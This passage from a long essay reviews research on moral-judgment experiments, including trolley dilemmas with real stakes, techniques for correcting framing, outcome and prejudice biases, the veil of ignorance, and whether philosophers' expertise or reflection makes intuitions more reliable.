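All these experiments use invented cases, and the most common objection is that they have poor ecological validity. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* describes a well-known version by Bauman and colleagues, who argue that trolley problems may not engage people or make them take the situation seriously, and that they resemble almost nothing in everyday life. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* adds that such cases may also trigger unusual ways of thinking. If so, the answers would be weak evidence about ordinary moral judgment, however carefully the experimenter controlled the room and the wording.

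However, the same paper describes an experiment in which the usual difference between diverting a threat and pushing a person remained when the victims lost a job, income or property rather than their lives. Strange and deadly outcomes are therefore not the only source of the pattern, although these losses were hypothetical too.

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) presented students in Ghent with a dilemma that appeared real. Each student entered a room with an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other one mouse. An experimenter explained that the five would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock. Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% did not press the button, while 34% of the 83 who only read about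 the situation said they would not press it.

The difference is large but hard to interpret. The written version asked "Would you press the button?", which calls for a prediction about oneself rather than a moral judgment. A student could think that pressing was right but expect to freeze. The students in the room were also, on average, 55% sure that no shock would come. However, most said they felt very uncomfortable, and excluding the skeptics did not change the results.

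A second finding has attracted more attention. All the students had earlier judged ten written dilemmas. Among those asked only what they would do, students who had approved more of sacrificing one to save several were more likely to say they would press the button (an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 means no link). Among students who faced the cages, the link was weaker and not statistically significant (1.35). Bostyn and colleagues conclude that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behavior. However, both ratios are so imprecise that the difference could easily be due to chance. Answers to the written dilemmas did predict how much people doubted their real decision and how uncomfortable it made them.

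A single button press is also a poor measure of anyone's tendencies. *Beyond Trolleyology*, which calls the evidence on this question "rather mixed", notes that many studies relied on one observation of judgment, one of behavior, or both. Random variation in either measure weakens the observed correlation between them. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by √(*ab*), where *a* and *b* are the shares of each measure's variation that reflect lasting differences between people. This share was high for the ten dilemmas, at about 0.86. If it were 0.5 for one button press, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as only 0.33.

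Later experiments with human victims found that hypothetical answers do predict real choices to some degree. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* describes two studies in which 794 participants could either let two people receive painful but safe electric shocks or redirect the shock to a third. Bostyn explains in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* that participants had answered written dilemmas two weeks earlier, and that to redirect the shock they had to walk up to the third person and press a button on that person's shoulder. The research summary says that the written answers "moderately predict" the real choices, while Bostyn's essay calls the connection "only very modest".

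After watching the first shocks, participants faced the same choice again. About a third changed their decision, mostly to share the pain more evenly. By then one side had already suffered and the other had not, so changing the decision was not inconsistent. Some participants gave reasons that the usual dilemmas leave out. One thought that the two people would suffer less because they had each other, and another did not want to interfere with chance, which had decided who sat where. Real situations can therefore change people's judgments by adding facts that matter to them, though a written case could include many of those facts.

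An experiment with real money gave similar results. *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) recruited 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley problems four or five years earlier. In the new task, the trolley destroyed other participants' one-dollar bonuses. People who had always chosen to save the greater number in the earlier problems were more likely to protect the greater number of bonuses, and those who had failed to act when acting would have saved more people were more likely to fail again. A dollar is a much smaller stake than a life, but the link is unlikely to be pure noise, since it held after at least four years and on a different task.

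Making an experiment more realistic does not always improve moral judgment. Bostyn and colleagues cite an experiment by FeldmanHall and others (2012) in which people were more willing to hurt someone for money when the money and the harm were real than when they were imaginary. The real choice is better evidence of how people will behave, but the imaginary one may be better evidence for deciding what values an AI system should follow. Real money brings back the self-interest that the experimenter wanted to remove, and what people do when tempted is a poor guide to what they think is right.

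### Virtual reality as a remedy

Cecchini and colleagues suggest that virtual reality could make experiments more lifelike while keeping them controlled. An experimenter can show every participant the same street, at the same speed, with the same people crossing it, without anyone getting hurt.

The evidence for this reply is encouraging but limited. Bostyn and colleagues cite two virtual-reality studies of trolley-type dilemmas, by Patil and colleagues (2014) and Francis and colleagues (2016), in which people were more willing to sacrifice one to save several than when they answered in writing. Students who faced the mice differed in the same direction from those who only read about them. This suggests that virtual reality reproduces some of what changes when a dilemma becomes real. A better test would put the same dilemma to people in writing, in virtual reality and in reality, but none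 of these experiments did that. People wearing a headset also know that the victims are not real, even though they see and hear an emergency.

The method is probably most useful for traffic cases. A written description has to use a word like "hit", "kill" or "fail to save" for what the car will do to a cyclist, and that choice may influence the answer. A simulation can show the speed, the distance and the cyclist without any of those words. But the designer still has to choose where to place the participant. People may give more weight to the passenger's safety when they watch from the passenger seat, and to the cyclist's when they watch from the curb. An experimenter could show the same crash from both positions to different groups and treat any difference in their verdicts as a framing effect.

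## Correcting particular biases

Some errors remain even when the setting and the question are as good as a researcher can make them. Participants may still react to a loaded word, judge a driver by whether he crashed rather than how he drove, be overconfident, or let a prejudice affect their answers. Cecchini and colleagues recommend a separate technique for each error. The trials behind these techniques vary a good deal in quality, and several did not test moral judgment.

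### Pointing out the frame

Their remedy for framing effects is to draw people's attention to the framing. They cite a trial about climate change from *A Simple Intervention to Reduce Framing Effects* (Baumer, Polletta and colleagues, 2015). Earlier research had found that American Republicans believe in "climate change" more readily than in "global warming". Baumer and colleagues asked people online either whether the world's temperature had been "going up", a phenomenon sometimes called global warming, or whether it had been "changing", a phenomenon sometimes called climate change. Half of the participants first read a short explanation of how frames shape political debates and then saw the key phrases highlighted in the question, but no participant learned that there was a second wording.

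The analysis covered 248 people who described themselves as liberal or conservative. Without the highlighting, conservatives' belief averaged 3.82 on a seven-point scale for global warming and 4.59 for climate change. (The paper attributes the second figure to liberals, apparently by mistake.) With the highlighting, the averages were 5.31 and 5.36, so the gap shrank from 0.77 points to 0.05. This is a striking result, but only 69 participants were conservatives, or about 17 for each version of the survey, and the researchers did not follow up to see whether the effect lasted.

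Highlighting closed the gap by raising both averages. Belief in global warming rose by about 1.5 points, twice the size of the gap that disappeared. If the technique had only removed the influence of the wording, both groups should have ended up between the two original averages, but they ended up above both. Baumer and colleagues suggest that thinking about frames led conservatives to question their earlier views. Some participants may also have taken the explanation as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. In either case, using this technique on a moral question could replace one influence with another.

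Whether the planet is warming is a factual question. The two terms also differ in meaning, so a person can consistently believe more firmly in one than in the other. The survey question about how much responsibility the US government should have for dealing with the problem came closer to moral judgment. Conservatives assigned the government more responsibility when they saw the highlighting, whichever term they read. But for this question, the test of whether highlighting weakened the wording's effect on conservatives was not significant (*p* = 0.15).

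It is also unclear whether the corrected answers are still intuitions. Cecchini and colleagues write that the technique works without analytical reasoning. Baumer and colleagues think attention to a frame probably replaces quick processing with more deliberate thought, although people who saw the highlighting took only slightly longer to answer (124 seconds on average, compared with 113). If Baumer and colleagues are right, the technique produces answers closer to considered judgments than to the fast, effortless reactions the proposal is meant to collect.

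Drawing attention to something does not always change people's judgments either, as Troop and Lagnado found when they made facts in their legal cases more prominent.

### Judging people by how things turned out

People blame someone more when her action turns out badly, even if luck decided the result. Psychologists call this an outcome effect. It is closely related to hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once an event has happened, that it was likely all along. *Moral Hindsight* reports both effects. People who knew that an action had caused harmful side effects judged it less permissible than people who knew only that it might cause them, and people who knew that no harm had followed judged it more permissible.

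*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants on how outcome effects arise and what reduces them. In the main story, Ms. Russel, a strawberry farmer, houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. She has taken precautions in the past, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. In one version, the river stays low. In the other, an unexpected storm floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children. Participants who read about the deaths blamed her more than those who read the harmless ending (*d* = 0.70) and wanted her punished much more (*d* = 1.18).

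Most of the extra blame came from a changed view of the risk. People who read about the flood thought Ms. Russel had more reason to expect one, so they considered her more negligent and blamed her more. Once Kneer and Skoczeń accounted for these beliefs statistically, the ending had no detectable effect of its own on blame, but about two-thirds of its effect on punishment remained.

Kneer and Skoczeń also checked whether people regard the difference as an error. They showed 84 other participants both endings side by side, with a different farmer in each. More than 60% blamed the two farmers equally, but 49% wanted equal punishment. In a second story, a driver testing a car speeds through an intersection and either hits another car or doesn't. There, 86% assigned equal blame and 48% equal punishment. Most people therefore seem to think luck should not affect blame, while about half think it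 should affect punishment.

The researchers then tried three corrections. Some participants estimated the risk before they learned the ending. Others read both possible endings and then learned which one had happened. A third group read an expert's estimate of the risk, which in the flood story was 5%. The table gives the remaining effect of a bad ending, measured as Cohen's *d*:

| Correction | Flood: blame | Flood: punishment | Speeding: blame | Speeding: punishment |
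|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 (0.94 in a repeat) | 1.18 (1.22 in a repeat) | 0.52 | 1.45 |
| Estimating the risk first | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Reading both endings | 0.48 | 0.44 | Not detectable | 0.91 |
| Reading an expert's estimate | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.12 |

Estimating the risk first helped least, and was the only one of the three corrections that did not significantly reduce the effect on blame when Kneer and Skoczeń pooled the two stories. The expert's figure might have helped even more if more people had accepted it, since over half of the participants who read it put the chance of a flood above 5%. Kneer and Skoczeń also mention a failed earlier attempt to reduce hindsight bias by explaining it to participants. A warning may help with a loaded word, but people warned about hindsight bias still know the outcome.

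The results for punishment are harder to interpret. If half of people think that punishment should depend on the outcome, a correction that removed the outcome's whole effect would override their considered view. Kneer and Skoczeń suggest that some effect is justified but that people exaggerate it when they see only one ending. Their experiments can't show how large the effect should be.

Nobes et al. (2023), who also traced outcome effects on blame mainly to perceived negligence, raise the possibility that people are revising their judgments rationally. A flood is evidence of how likely the river is to flood. Suppose a reader thinks the yearly chance of a flood is either 5% or 20%, and considers both equally likely, so her best estimate is 12.5%. After a flood, the higher figure becomes four times as likely as the lower one, so her estimate should rise to 17%. After a dry year, it should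 fall to about 12%. Two reasonable people who read different endings would therefore disagree about the risk.

Most people judged the two farmers alike when they rated them side by side, and Kneer and Skoczeń argue that this reveals a bias. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a rational reader who saw two identical farms would combine the evidence from both and assign them the same risk. The expert's figure is useful whether or not the ratings reveal a bias, since someone who already knows that the chance of a flood was 5% learns nothing more about that chance when the flood happens.

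But the expert has to be right. Kneer and Skoczeń suggest that courts should hold such testimony to the scientific consensus because it influences people so strongly. A survey about self-driving cars would need the same care, because a wrong figure for crash risk would bias every participant's answer in the same direction.

Participants in these experiments gave their judgments in the same session as the correction, so the results don't show how long the improvement lasts. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (2022), people's estimates after two weeks depended on the last answer they had given, biased or unbiased, and not on what they knew about the outcome. A person who states a corrected judgment may therefore keep it, although that study did not concern morality.

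### Moral errors that begin as factual errors

The flood experiments are relevant to Thomas's defense of moral intuitions, which holds that many moral biases come from mistaken beliefs about the facts. He adapts an old reply to the argument that moral disagreement makes intuitions unreliable. Two people may disagree about torture only because one of them thinks it produces useful information and the other doesn't. If they settled that question, the moral dispute would disappear. Thomas applies the same reasoning to one person who gives conflicting answers:

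1. Most people accept that two cases with the same facts deserve the same moral verdict.
2. If someone gives different verdicts on two descriptions of one case, she has therefore probably formed different beliefs about the facts.
3. Correcting those beliefs would remove the conflict between her verdicts.
4. Nobody can derive a moral conclusion from facts alone, so the correction does not turn her verdict into an inference. Her intuition can still be justified without one.

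In the "kill" wording of the trolley problem, for example, the options mention the death of the one person but not the rescue of the five. Thomas suggests that some readers then doubt whether pulling the lever would save anybody. If so, it makes sense for them to object to pulling it.

Thomas and the philosopher Eddy Nahmias looked for evidence by surveying about 330 students on 16 dilemmas. In one dilemma, water is pouring into an underwater research station, and a closing door has trapped a man's arm. Unless someone cuts off the arm and leaves him to drown, everyone will die. Participants said how appropriate it would be to do this and how likely it was that everyone would otherwise drown. Some doubted that everyone would drown, although it was part of the story, and they were more likely to object to cutting off the arm. Participants' beliefs about what would happen if nobody acted predicted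 their moral judgments in all 16 dilemmas.

Thomas concedes that this is only a correlation. People who disapproved of the act might have convinced themselves that it was unnecessary. Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments are better evidence, because they used expert testimony to change a factual belief directly. The testimony reduced the effect of the outcome on blame by almost half in the flood story and by about a quarter in the speeding story. Dabbagh's clearer wording of trolley questions almost removed an order effect, which also suggests that some apparent moral inconsistency is misunderstanding.

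The argument is limited because someone can accept that equal cases deserve equal verdicts and still break that rule without noticing. In the order effect on Switch, for example, judging Footbridge first doesn't obviously change what people believe about the lever or the track. They may instead give more weight to the one death, which no factual correction would change.

Where Thomas is right, researchers can tell participants when they have misread a case and let them judge again. This would be especially useful for questions about AI, since many people probably have mistaken beliefs about what it can do.

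### Overconfidence

A person is overconfident if she is right less often than she expects to be. Researchers can measure this in a quiz by counting correct answers. For example, someone who is 90% sure of each of 100 answers expects to get about 90 right, but may get only 70. Nobody can count correct moral verdicts this way, so a trial can show that a technique lowers people's confidence in their moral verdicts, but not that the lower confidence is more accurate.

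Cecchini and colleagues suggest telling people that a question is controversial. They cite Jennifer Wright's *Tracking instability in our philosophical judgments* (2013), in which participants learned that experts disagreed about certain philosophical cases. This made some of their judgments unstable, and they became less confident in them. A second study indicated that confidence fell because of this instability, not merely because people had heard conflicting opinions.

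That is encouraging, because it means people can partly sense which of their judgments are shaky. But it also makes the technique less promising for correcting overconfidence. If hearing about disagreement lowers confidence only when it unsettles a judgment, someone with a firm prejudice may hear that experts disagree and remain just as sure.

The other suggestion is to ask people to consider the opposite answer. Cecchini and colleagues cite André Mata's *Social metacognition in moral judgment* (2019), which links conflict over a moral decision to taking other people's perspectives. Understanding why someone else might disagree is valuable, but it is not the same as having the right amount of confidence.

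In a well-known 1984 experiment, Lord, Lepper and Preston tested a similar instruction on a morally charged subject. They gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment research on whether it deters murder. People tend to find more faults in a study when they dislike its conclusion. Asking participants to be fair and unbiased did not reduce this bias, but it helped to ask whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. However, participants were evaluating evidence, not deciding whether executions are wrong. The flood story in which participants read both endings is a closer test of moral judgment, and there too, thinking about a specific alternative reduced a bias.

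Lowering confidence is also a problem for the proposal, which counts only confident judgments as intuitions. If every participant first hears that the question is controversial, fewer answers will be confident enough to count. The remaining answers may come from the people whose confidence is hardest to lower, who are not necessarily the best judges.

### Prejudice

To reduce prejudice, Cecchini and colleagues recommend exposing people to examples that contradict a stereotype, such as pictures of famous and admired African Americans. Citing a 2013 review by the psychologist Nilanjana Dasgupta, they write that a large body of evidence shows that this "strongly reduces implicit biases", which are associations that affect people's responses without deliberate thought. Researchers usually measure these biases by how fast people respond. If someone sorts words faster when pleasant words share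 a key with white faces than when they share one with Black faces, researchers count the difference as an implicit preference for white people.

In an influential 2001 experiment, Dasgupta and Anthony Greenwald showed participants pictures of admired Black people, such as Martin Luther King, and disliked white people, such as the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer. The participants' implicit preference for white people weakened and was still weaker a day later, but their stated racial attitudes did not change. Joy-Gaba and Nosek repeated the procedure in 2010 with much larger samples and found a far smaller effect.

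*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies of this and many other procedures, with 87,418 participants. Implicit measures did change, but the effects were often smaller than *d* = 0.30. At that size, about 58% of the time, a random person who had gone through the procedure would show less bias than a random person who had not. Tests for bias in the studies themselves suggested that even these effects could be inflated.

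Cecchini and colleagues cite this meta-analysis to support their claim that experimenters can use people's goals and motivations to weaken stereotypes. It partly supports the claim, since procedures that invoked goals were among those that changed implicit measures most. But procedures that taxed people's mental resources were also among them, and exhausting people is not a sensible way to improve their moral judgment, so a procedure can change implicit measures without making people judge more fairly.

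The effects also seem to fade quickly. In a 2016 study with 6,321 participants, Lai and colleagues tested nine procedures that reduced implicit racial preferences immediately. None still had an effect after a delay of several hours to several days. This matters a great deal for reducing discrimination at work, but much less for a survey of moral intuitions, where the improvement needs to last only until the participant has answered. Cecchini and colleagues themselves write of freeing participants from prejudice temporarily.

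The more serious problem is that a moral judgment is an explicit answer to a question, and Forscher and colleagues found that the procedures changed explicit measures less, and less consistently, than implicit ones. They also found that the procedures generally produced trivial changes in behavior, and saw no sign that changes in implicit measures led to changes in explicit attitudes or behavior. If a picture of Martin Luther King makes someone sort words a little differently, there is little reason to expect her to judge a Black defendant more fairly.

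Most of the studies used brief procedures in a single session, and many of the participants were university students. Other methods, such as longer programs, might work better. Calvin Lai, one of the lead researchers, says in Neuroscience News' *Change the bias, change the behavior?* that the team would need more carefully controlled studies to distinguish between the possible explanations for its findings. For now, a researcher in the article *Research questions link between unconscious bias and behavior* advises against using this body of work to inform public policy.

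Survey designers can often take the simpler option of leaving out the information that triggers a prejudice. Freedman and colleagues left their kidney patients' race out of the survey, so participants could not favor one race over another. This works only for features that are irrelevant to the decision. A patient's age or drinking may be relevant, and if the survey includes them, participants can still act on a prejudice against old people or heavy drinkers. Researchers could not tell from the answers whether a participant was acting on prejudice or on a legitimate reason.

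### Self-interest and the veil of ignorance

Cecchini and colleagues also count personal interest as a source of bias, but they offer no specific technique for removing it. The best-known candidate is the veil of ignorance, which Rawls made famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People choose principles for a society without knowing which position in it they will occupy. Someone who doesn't know whether she will be rich or poor, for example, cannot design the tax system to suit herself.

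The veil can remove self-interest from a medical decision. In 2021, Karen Huang, Joshua Greene, Max Bazerman and two colleagues asked people whether a hospital should give its last ventilator to a younger patient, who would probably gain more years of life, or use a rule that ignored age, such as first come, first served. Older participants tended to oppose favoring the young, but they came to support it when asked to imagine not knowing which patient they would be. The researchers found this in two studies, with 414 and 1,276 participants.

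Huang, Greene and Bazerman had already tested the method more widely in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019). In seven experiments with 6,261 people, participants first said what they would want if they did not know which person affected by a dilemma they would be. They then judged the ordinary version. This made them more willing to push the man in Footbridge, to give real money to the more effective of two charities, and to favor self-driving cars that save the most lives. Further tests indicated that people were not simply repeating their first answer or thinking about probabilities.

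The arithmetic of Footbridge explains much of the result. Six people are at risk. If a participant is equally likely to be any of them, she has a five in six chance of surviving if someone pushes the man and a one in six chance if nobody does. Almost anyone who wants to live would choose the push. But participants had nothing to gain from either answer in the original dilemma, so the veil can't have improved their judgment by removing self-interest. It must have changed which considerations they took into account.

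The main objection to using the veil of ignorance to correct bias is that it leaves out rights, so it will tend to favor theories that also leave them out. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill the man on the bridge without his consent is considering whether anyone may do this to him, and her view doesn't rest on expecting to be him. Behind the veil, she instead considers which gamble she would prefer. In the ventilator case, the veil similarly favors the patient with the most years to gain over the one who arrived first.

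However, the veil can also lead people to favor the worst-off over the greatest total benefit. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger et al., 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 participants. In a game, group members gathered resources from unequal starting positions. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off members first or increase the group's total. Those who did not know their own position chose to help the worst-off more often than those who knew it.

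Their choices were also fairly stable. When participants later learned their positions and could choose again, those who had first chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep their original principle, even if changing it would have benefited them. They may have done so partly to stay consistent with their first answer. Still, people would have more reason to accept a rule if they chose it before learning how it affects them.

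Philosophers have long disagreed about what people should choose behind the veil. Suppose one policy would give three people 10, 10 and 1 units of some benefit, and another would give them 6, 6 and 4. The economist John Harsanyi argued that a person with an equal chance of being anyone should choose the highest average, here the first policy. Rawls thought that people should protect themselves against the worst position and would choose the second. Both policies are impartial, so removing self-interest does not determine which one to choose. The answer depends on how the researcher describes the chances and which options she offers.

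The veil is therefore most useful when participants have a personal stake and the question is how to divide benefits or risks. Car owners could use it to decide how a self-driving car should divide risk between its passengers and a cyclist. It is less suitable for people who already have no stake, or for judgments about promises, consent and punishment, where it can change the moral question as well as participants' motives.

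### The techniques compared

None of the trials in the table combined techniques from different rows, so they can't show whether an expert's estimate and a request to consider the opposite view would work better together or one would interfere with the other.

| Technique | Evidence | Did it test moral judgment? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting the frame | Baumer and colleagues: gap between wordings fell from 0.77 to 0.05 points | Mostly factual belief, with a weaker result for government responsibility | Only 69 conservatives, no follow-up, and both averages rose |
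| Making relevant facts prominent | Troop and Lagnado (2025): did not reproduce the effect of comparing cases | Yes, in legal cases | Unclear why comparison works better |
| Clarifying the question | Dabbagh: order effect fell from 29 percentage points to 2 | Yes | Several changes made together |
| Estimating the risk first | Kneer and Skoczeń: no significant reduction in the effect on blame | Yes | Two stories, one session |
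| Reading both endings | Kneer and Skoczeń: effect on blame halved in one story and undetectable in the other | Yes | No test of duration |
| Giving an expert's estimate | Kneer and Skoczeń: effect on blame fell to about 0.4 | Yes | Depends on an accurate expert |
| Saying that experts disagree | Wright: confidence fell when judgments became unstable | Philosophical judgments | No way to tell whether the new confidence is more accurate |
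| Considering the opposite | Lord, Lepper and Preston: fairer evaluation of research | No, evaluation of evidence | Little direct evidence on moral confidence |
| Showing counter-stereotypes | Forscher and colleagues: effects of this and other procedures often below 0.30 | No, mainly implicit measures | Trivial changes in behavior |
| Veil of ignorance | Huang and colleagues; Weidinger and colleagues: shifts toward the greater good or the worst-off | Yes | Can favor particular moral theories |

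## Whether training, reflection and discussion help

A technique aimed at a particular bias can correct only an error that researchers already know about. Training in ethics, time to reflect and discussion with other people might also correct errors that nobody has noticed. If they do, researchers could recruit participants with practice in moral reasoning, or give all participants more time to think and a chance to talk with others before recording their answers.

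### Trained philosophers

Most experiments on wording and order tested students or members of the public. Some philosophers reply that these were the wrong people to test, an argument called the expertise defense. They argue that ordinary people's poor intuitions about infinity are no reason to distrust mathematics, and that trained philosophers might likewise be harder to mislead about trolley problems.

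Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether philosophers' moral judgments are steadier than other people's by changing the order of the cases. Among professional philosophers, 73% rated pushing the man and pulling the lever as equally good or bad if they judged the push first, but only 54% did if they judged the lever first. That is a difference of 19 percentage points, compared with 16 for other academics and 15 for people without an advanced degree. Among philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics, the difference was 25 points. Chance could explain the differences between the groups, but nothing suggested that philosophers were less affected by order.

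In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then looked for conditions that would reduce the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged two trolley cases and two problems modeled on the disease problem. The researchers asked half of the participants to consider arguments for and against their first reaction, and to think about how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. These participants had to wait 15 seconds after reading before they could answer. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 seconds for the others.

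The wording had a large effect on both groups. In the first disaster problem they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described people dying, but only 32% when the options described people being saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. The gap was slightly larger for philosophers, but not significantly so.

Each participant then faced a second disaster with the opposite wording, and the first wording influenced the second answer. People who had started with the "save" version were less willing to gamble in the "die" version than people who saw the "die" version first, and those who had started with the "die" version were more willing to gamble in the "save" version. This is some evidence against Mandel's suggestion that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", because the words should then mean the same in the second problem as in the first.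 Philosophers who knew the experiment presumably also knew that the numbers were exact.

Reflection changed people's verdicts but did not detectably reduce any of these effects. Of those told to reflect, 39% gave their two trolley cases the same rating, compared with 54% of the others. Those told to reflect evidently used the time to distinguish between the cases, but the order of the cases affected them about as much as it affected everyone else.

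Familiarity with the trolley problem didn't help either. About three-quarters of the philosophers already knew both the problem and the main principle that philosophers use to explain it. About 40% said they had held a stable opinion on it before the study, and 20% called themselves experts on it. None of these groups showed smaller order effects than the remaining philosophers. Among professors specializing in ethics, order changed the share who rated the two cases equally by 30 percentage points, compared with 10 for the other philosophers. That comparison included only 99 such professors, so the difference may be due to chance.

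A minute and a half of solitary thought is still far less than the careful inquiry Rawls had in mind. The results are strong evidence against the usefulness of the kind of reflection a survey designer could easily add to a questionnaire, but weaker evidence about what a philosopher might achieve in six months of work on one problem.

The evidence on principles is more mixed. In the 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a side effect. 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when the order of two pairs of cases encouraged them to see a difference within each pair, compared with 28% when the order encouraged them to see none. Some of them seem to have chosen a principle to fit verdicts that the order had influenced. That would be a serious problem for Cecchini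 and colleagues, who want to justify intuitions by connecting them with principles. In the 2015 study, however, order made no significant difference to philosophers' support for the doctrine (59% and 62%).

### Whether the tests were fair

In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini finds it odd that the order of the questions affected the philosophers' answers at all. Someone who has taught the trolley problem for twenty years should remember the answer she settled on long ago and report it, whatever order the questions come in.

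Rini considers four explanations. Some participants may not have been experts, and others may have rushed. Some may have been undecided, which the survey gave them no way to say. Others may have opinions that change from one occasion to the next. Only the last possibility threatens the expertise defense, and only if these philosophers wrongly believe that their opinions are stable. If they know that their view of the trolley problem wavers, they can avoid building a theory on it.

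The 2015 study partly addresses this, because philosophers who claimed stable opinions showed order effects at least as large as the others'. Rini has replied that professionals may be reluctant to call their own opinions unstable, so their reports may not identify those whose opinions are stable. She proposes a better test, in which the same philosophers would be questioned twice, some time apart, could answer "no settled view", and would say how confident they are. Jennifer Wright had earlier found that ordinary people's confident judgments were less likely to change with order, so confidence may indicate stability better than a general claim to have stable views.

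Philosophers' moral judgments also seemed to depend on whether they were judging themselves or someone else. In *Moral intuitions*, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) used a story in which a captain is about to execute twenty villagers but will free the rest if a visitor shoots one. Of 62 philosophers, 36% thought the visitor was morally obligated to shoot when the story said "you", and 9% when it said "Jim". Undergraduates showed the opposite pattern, with 19% for "you" and 53% for "Jim". The same reversal appeared in a trolley case.

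This finding has not held up well. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five biases on moral philosophers and lay people in a larger, preregistered study, and concluded that the actor-observer effect is probably absent in both groups. But they confirmed that framing affects philosophers too. The disease problem produced the largest effect of the five, and the only one that was clearly significant among philosophers.

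Philosophers may have had an advantage in another case, where a man can divert a shark from five swimmers toward a fisherman. Lay people were more willing to approve if the question mentioned saving the five rather than killing the fisherman, while the wording had no significant effect on philosophers. But the effect on lay people would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests, and a significant effect in one group but not the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. Horvath and Wiegmann themselves call the advantage "cold comfort" for the expertise defense, because nobody can predict without an experiment where it will appear.

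Other studies also provide little evidence that philosophical training improves moral intuitions. *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* reports that adding irrelevant alternatives to the footbridge case made people rate pushing the man more favorably, and that moral philosophers were no less susceptible than lay people. In Warsaw, Maćkiewicz, Kuś and Hensel followed philosophy undergraduates and a comparison group for three and a half years to see how their judgments about thought experiments changed. According to Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* (2023), the researchers concluded that their data fit, at best, the weakest of three accounts of how training could improve such judgments. In *Survey*, Bauer (2026) announced a new study of philosophers' intuitions by Ivar Hannikainen and Joshua Knobe, which was still recruiting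 in July 2026.

Kauppinen argues in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* that these tests don't measure the relevant expertise. Philosophers normally consider a case alongside related cases and in the light of a theory, then examine their first verdict and expose it to criticism. An isolated survey question omits all of this. The reply is reasonable, but it places the expertise in the later scrutiny rather than the first reaction. A project that collects quick judgments would therefore gain little by asking ethicists instead of the public, and would lose the variety of participants that Cecchini and colleagues want.

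### Strong arguments and time to think

Reflection might work better if people had something new to reflect on. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, gave participants the story of the siblings who secretly sleep together, followed by either a strong or a weak argument that they had done nothing wrong. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved because inbreeding harms children, a reason that doesn't apply when the couple use contraception. The weak argument was that their lovemaking added to the amount of love in the world. Some participants could answer at once, and others first had two minutes to think.

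The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only if they had time to think, which suggests that they used the time to judge the reasons. This is better evidence of good reasoning than a change of opinion alone. If time had made everyone more lenient whichever argument they read, the reason might only have been that their disgust had faded.

The result has not replicated. A later paper of the same name, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), reports two preregistered replications with 347 and 717 Czech students. In the smaller one, neither the strength of the argument nor time to think made a difference. In the larger one, the strong argument had a very small advantage, and two minutes of thought did not increase it. The effect may depend on the students or the setting, but it is probably absent or much smaller than it first seemed.

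Paxton and colleagues also tried to make people more reflective. Before judging moral dilemmas, some participants solved short puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The obvious answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Those who solved the puzzles first were more willing to approve of harming one person for the greater good. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the paper's findings, at least one of which concerned the puzzles.

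More recent work hasn't settled how reflection affects moral judgment. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a study in which thinking about the reasons for a choice made people more sensitive to moral rules but no more sensitive to consequences, roughly the opposite of what Paxton and colleagues found. Extra time alone seems to have little effect. In *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, a 2023 study of about 1,500 people, those who had to wait took more than twice as long to answer as those under time pressure, but the two groups' moral judgments did not differ significantly.

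As with the veil of ignorance, even a reliable shift toward judgments that favor the greater good would be an improvement only according to some moral theories. The interaction that Paxton and colleagues looked for partly avoids this problem, because a researcher doesn't have to decide whether an argument's conclusion is true before testing whether people respond to the argument's quality.

### Why other people might help

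The psychologist Hugo Mercier and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber are not surprised that solitary reflection achieves so little. In *Why do humans reason?*, they propose that reasoning evolved for argument, to help people persuade others and assess what others tell them. Someone reasoning alone tends to look for support for what she already believes, and she accepts weak reasons because nobody challenges them. She is more demanding of other people's reasons, since a bad argument could mislead her.

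In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier tested whether people judge other people's arguments more critically than their own. Participants solved reasoning problems and explained their answers. Later they evaluated what they took to be other people's explanations, one of which was secretly their own. Among those who did not notice, more than half rejected their own argument. They rejected it more often when it supported a wrong answer, so they were not rejecting arguments indiscriminately.

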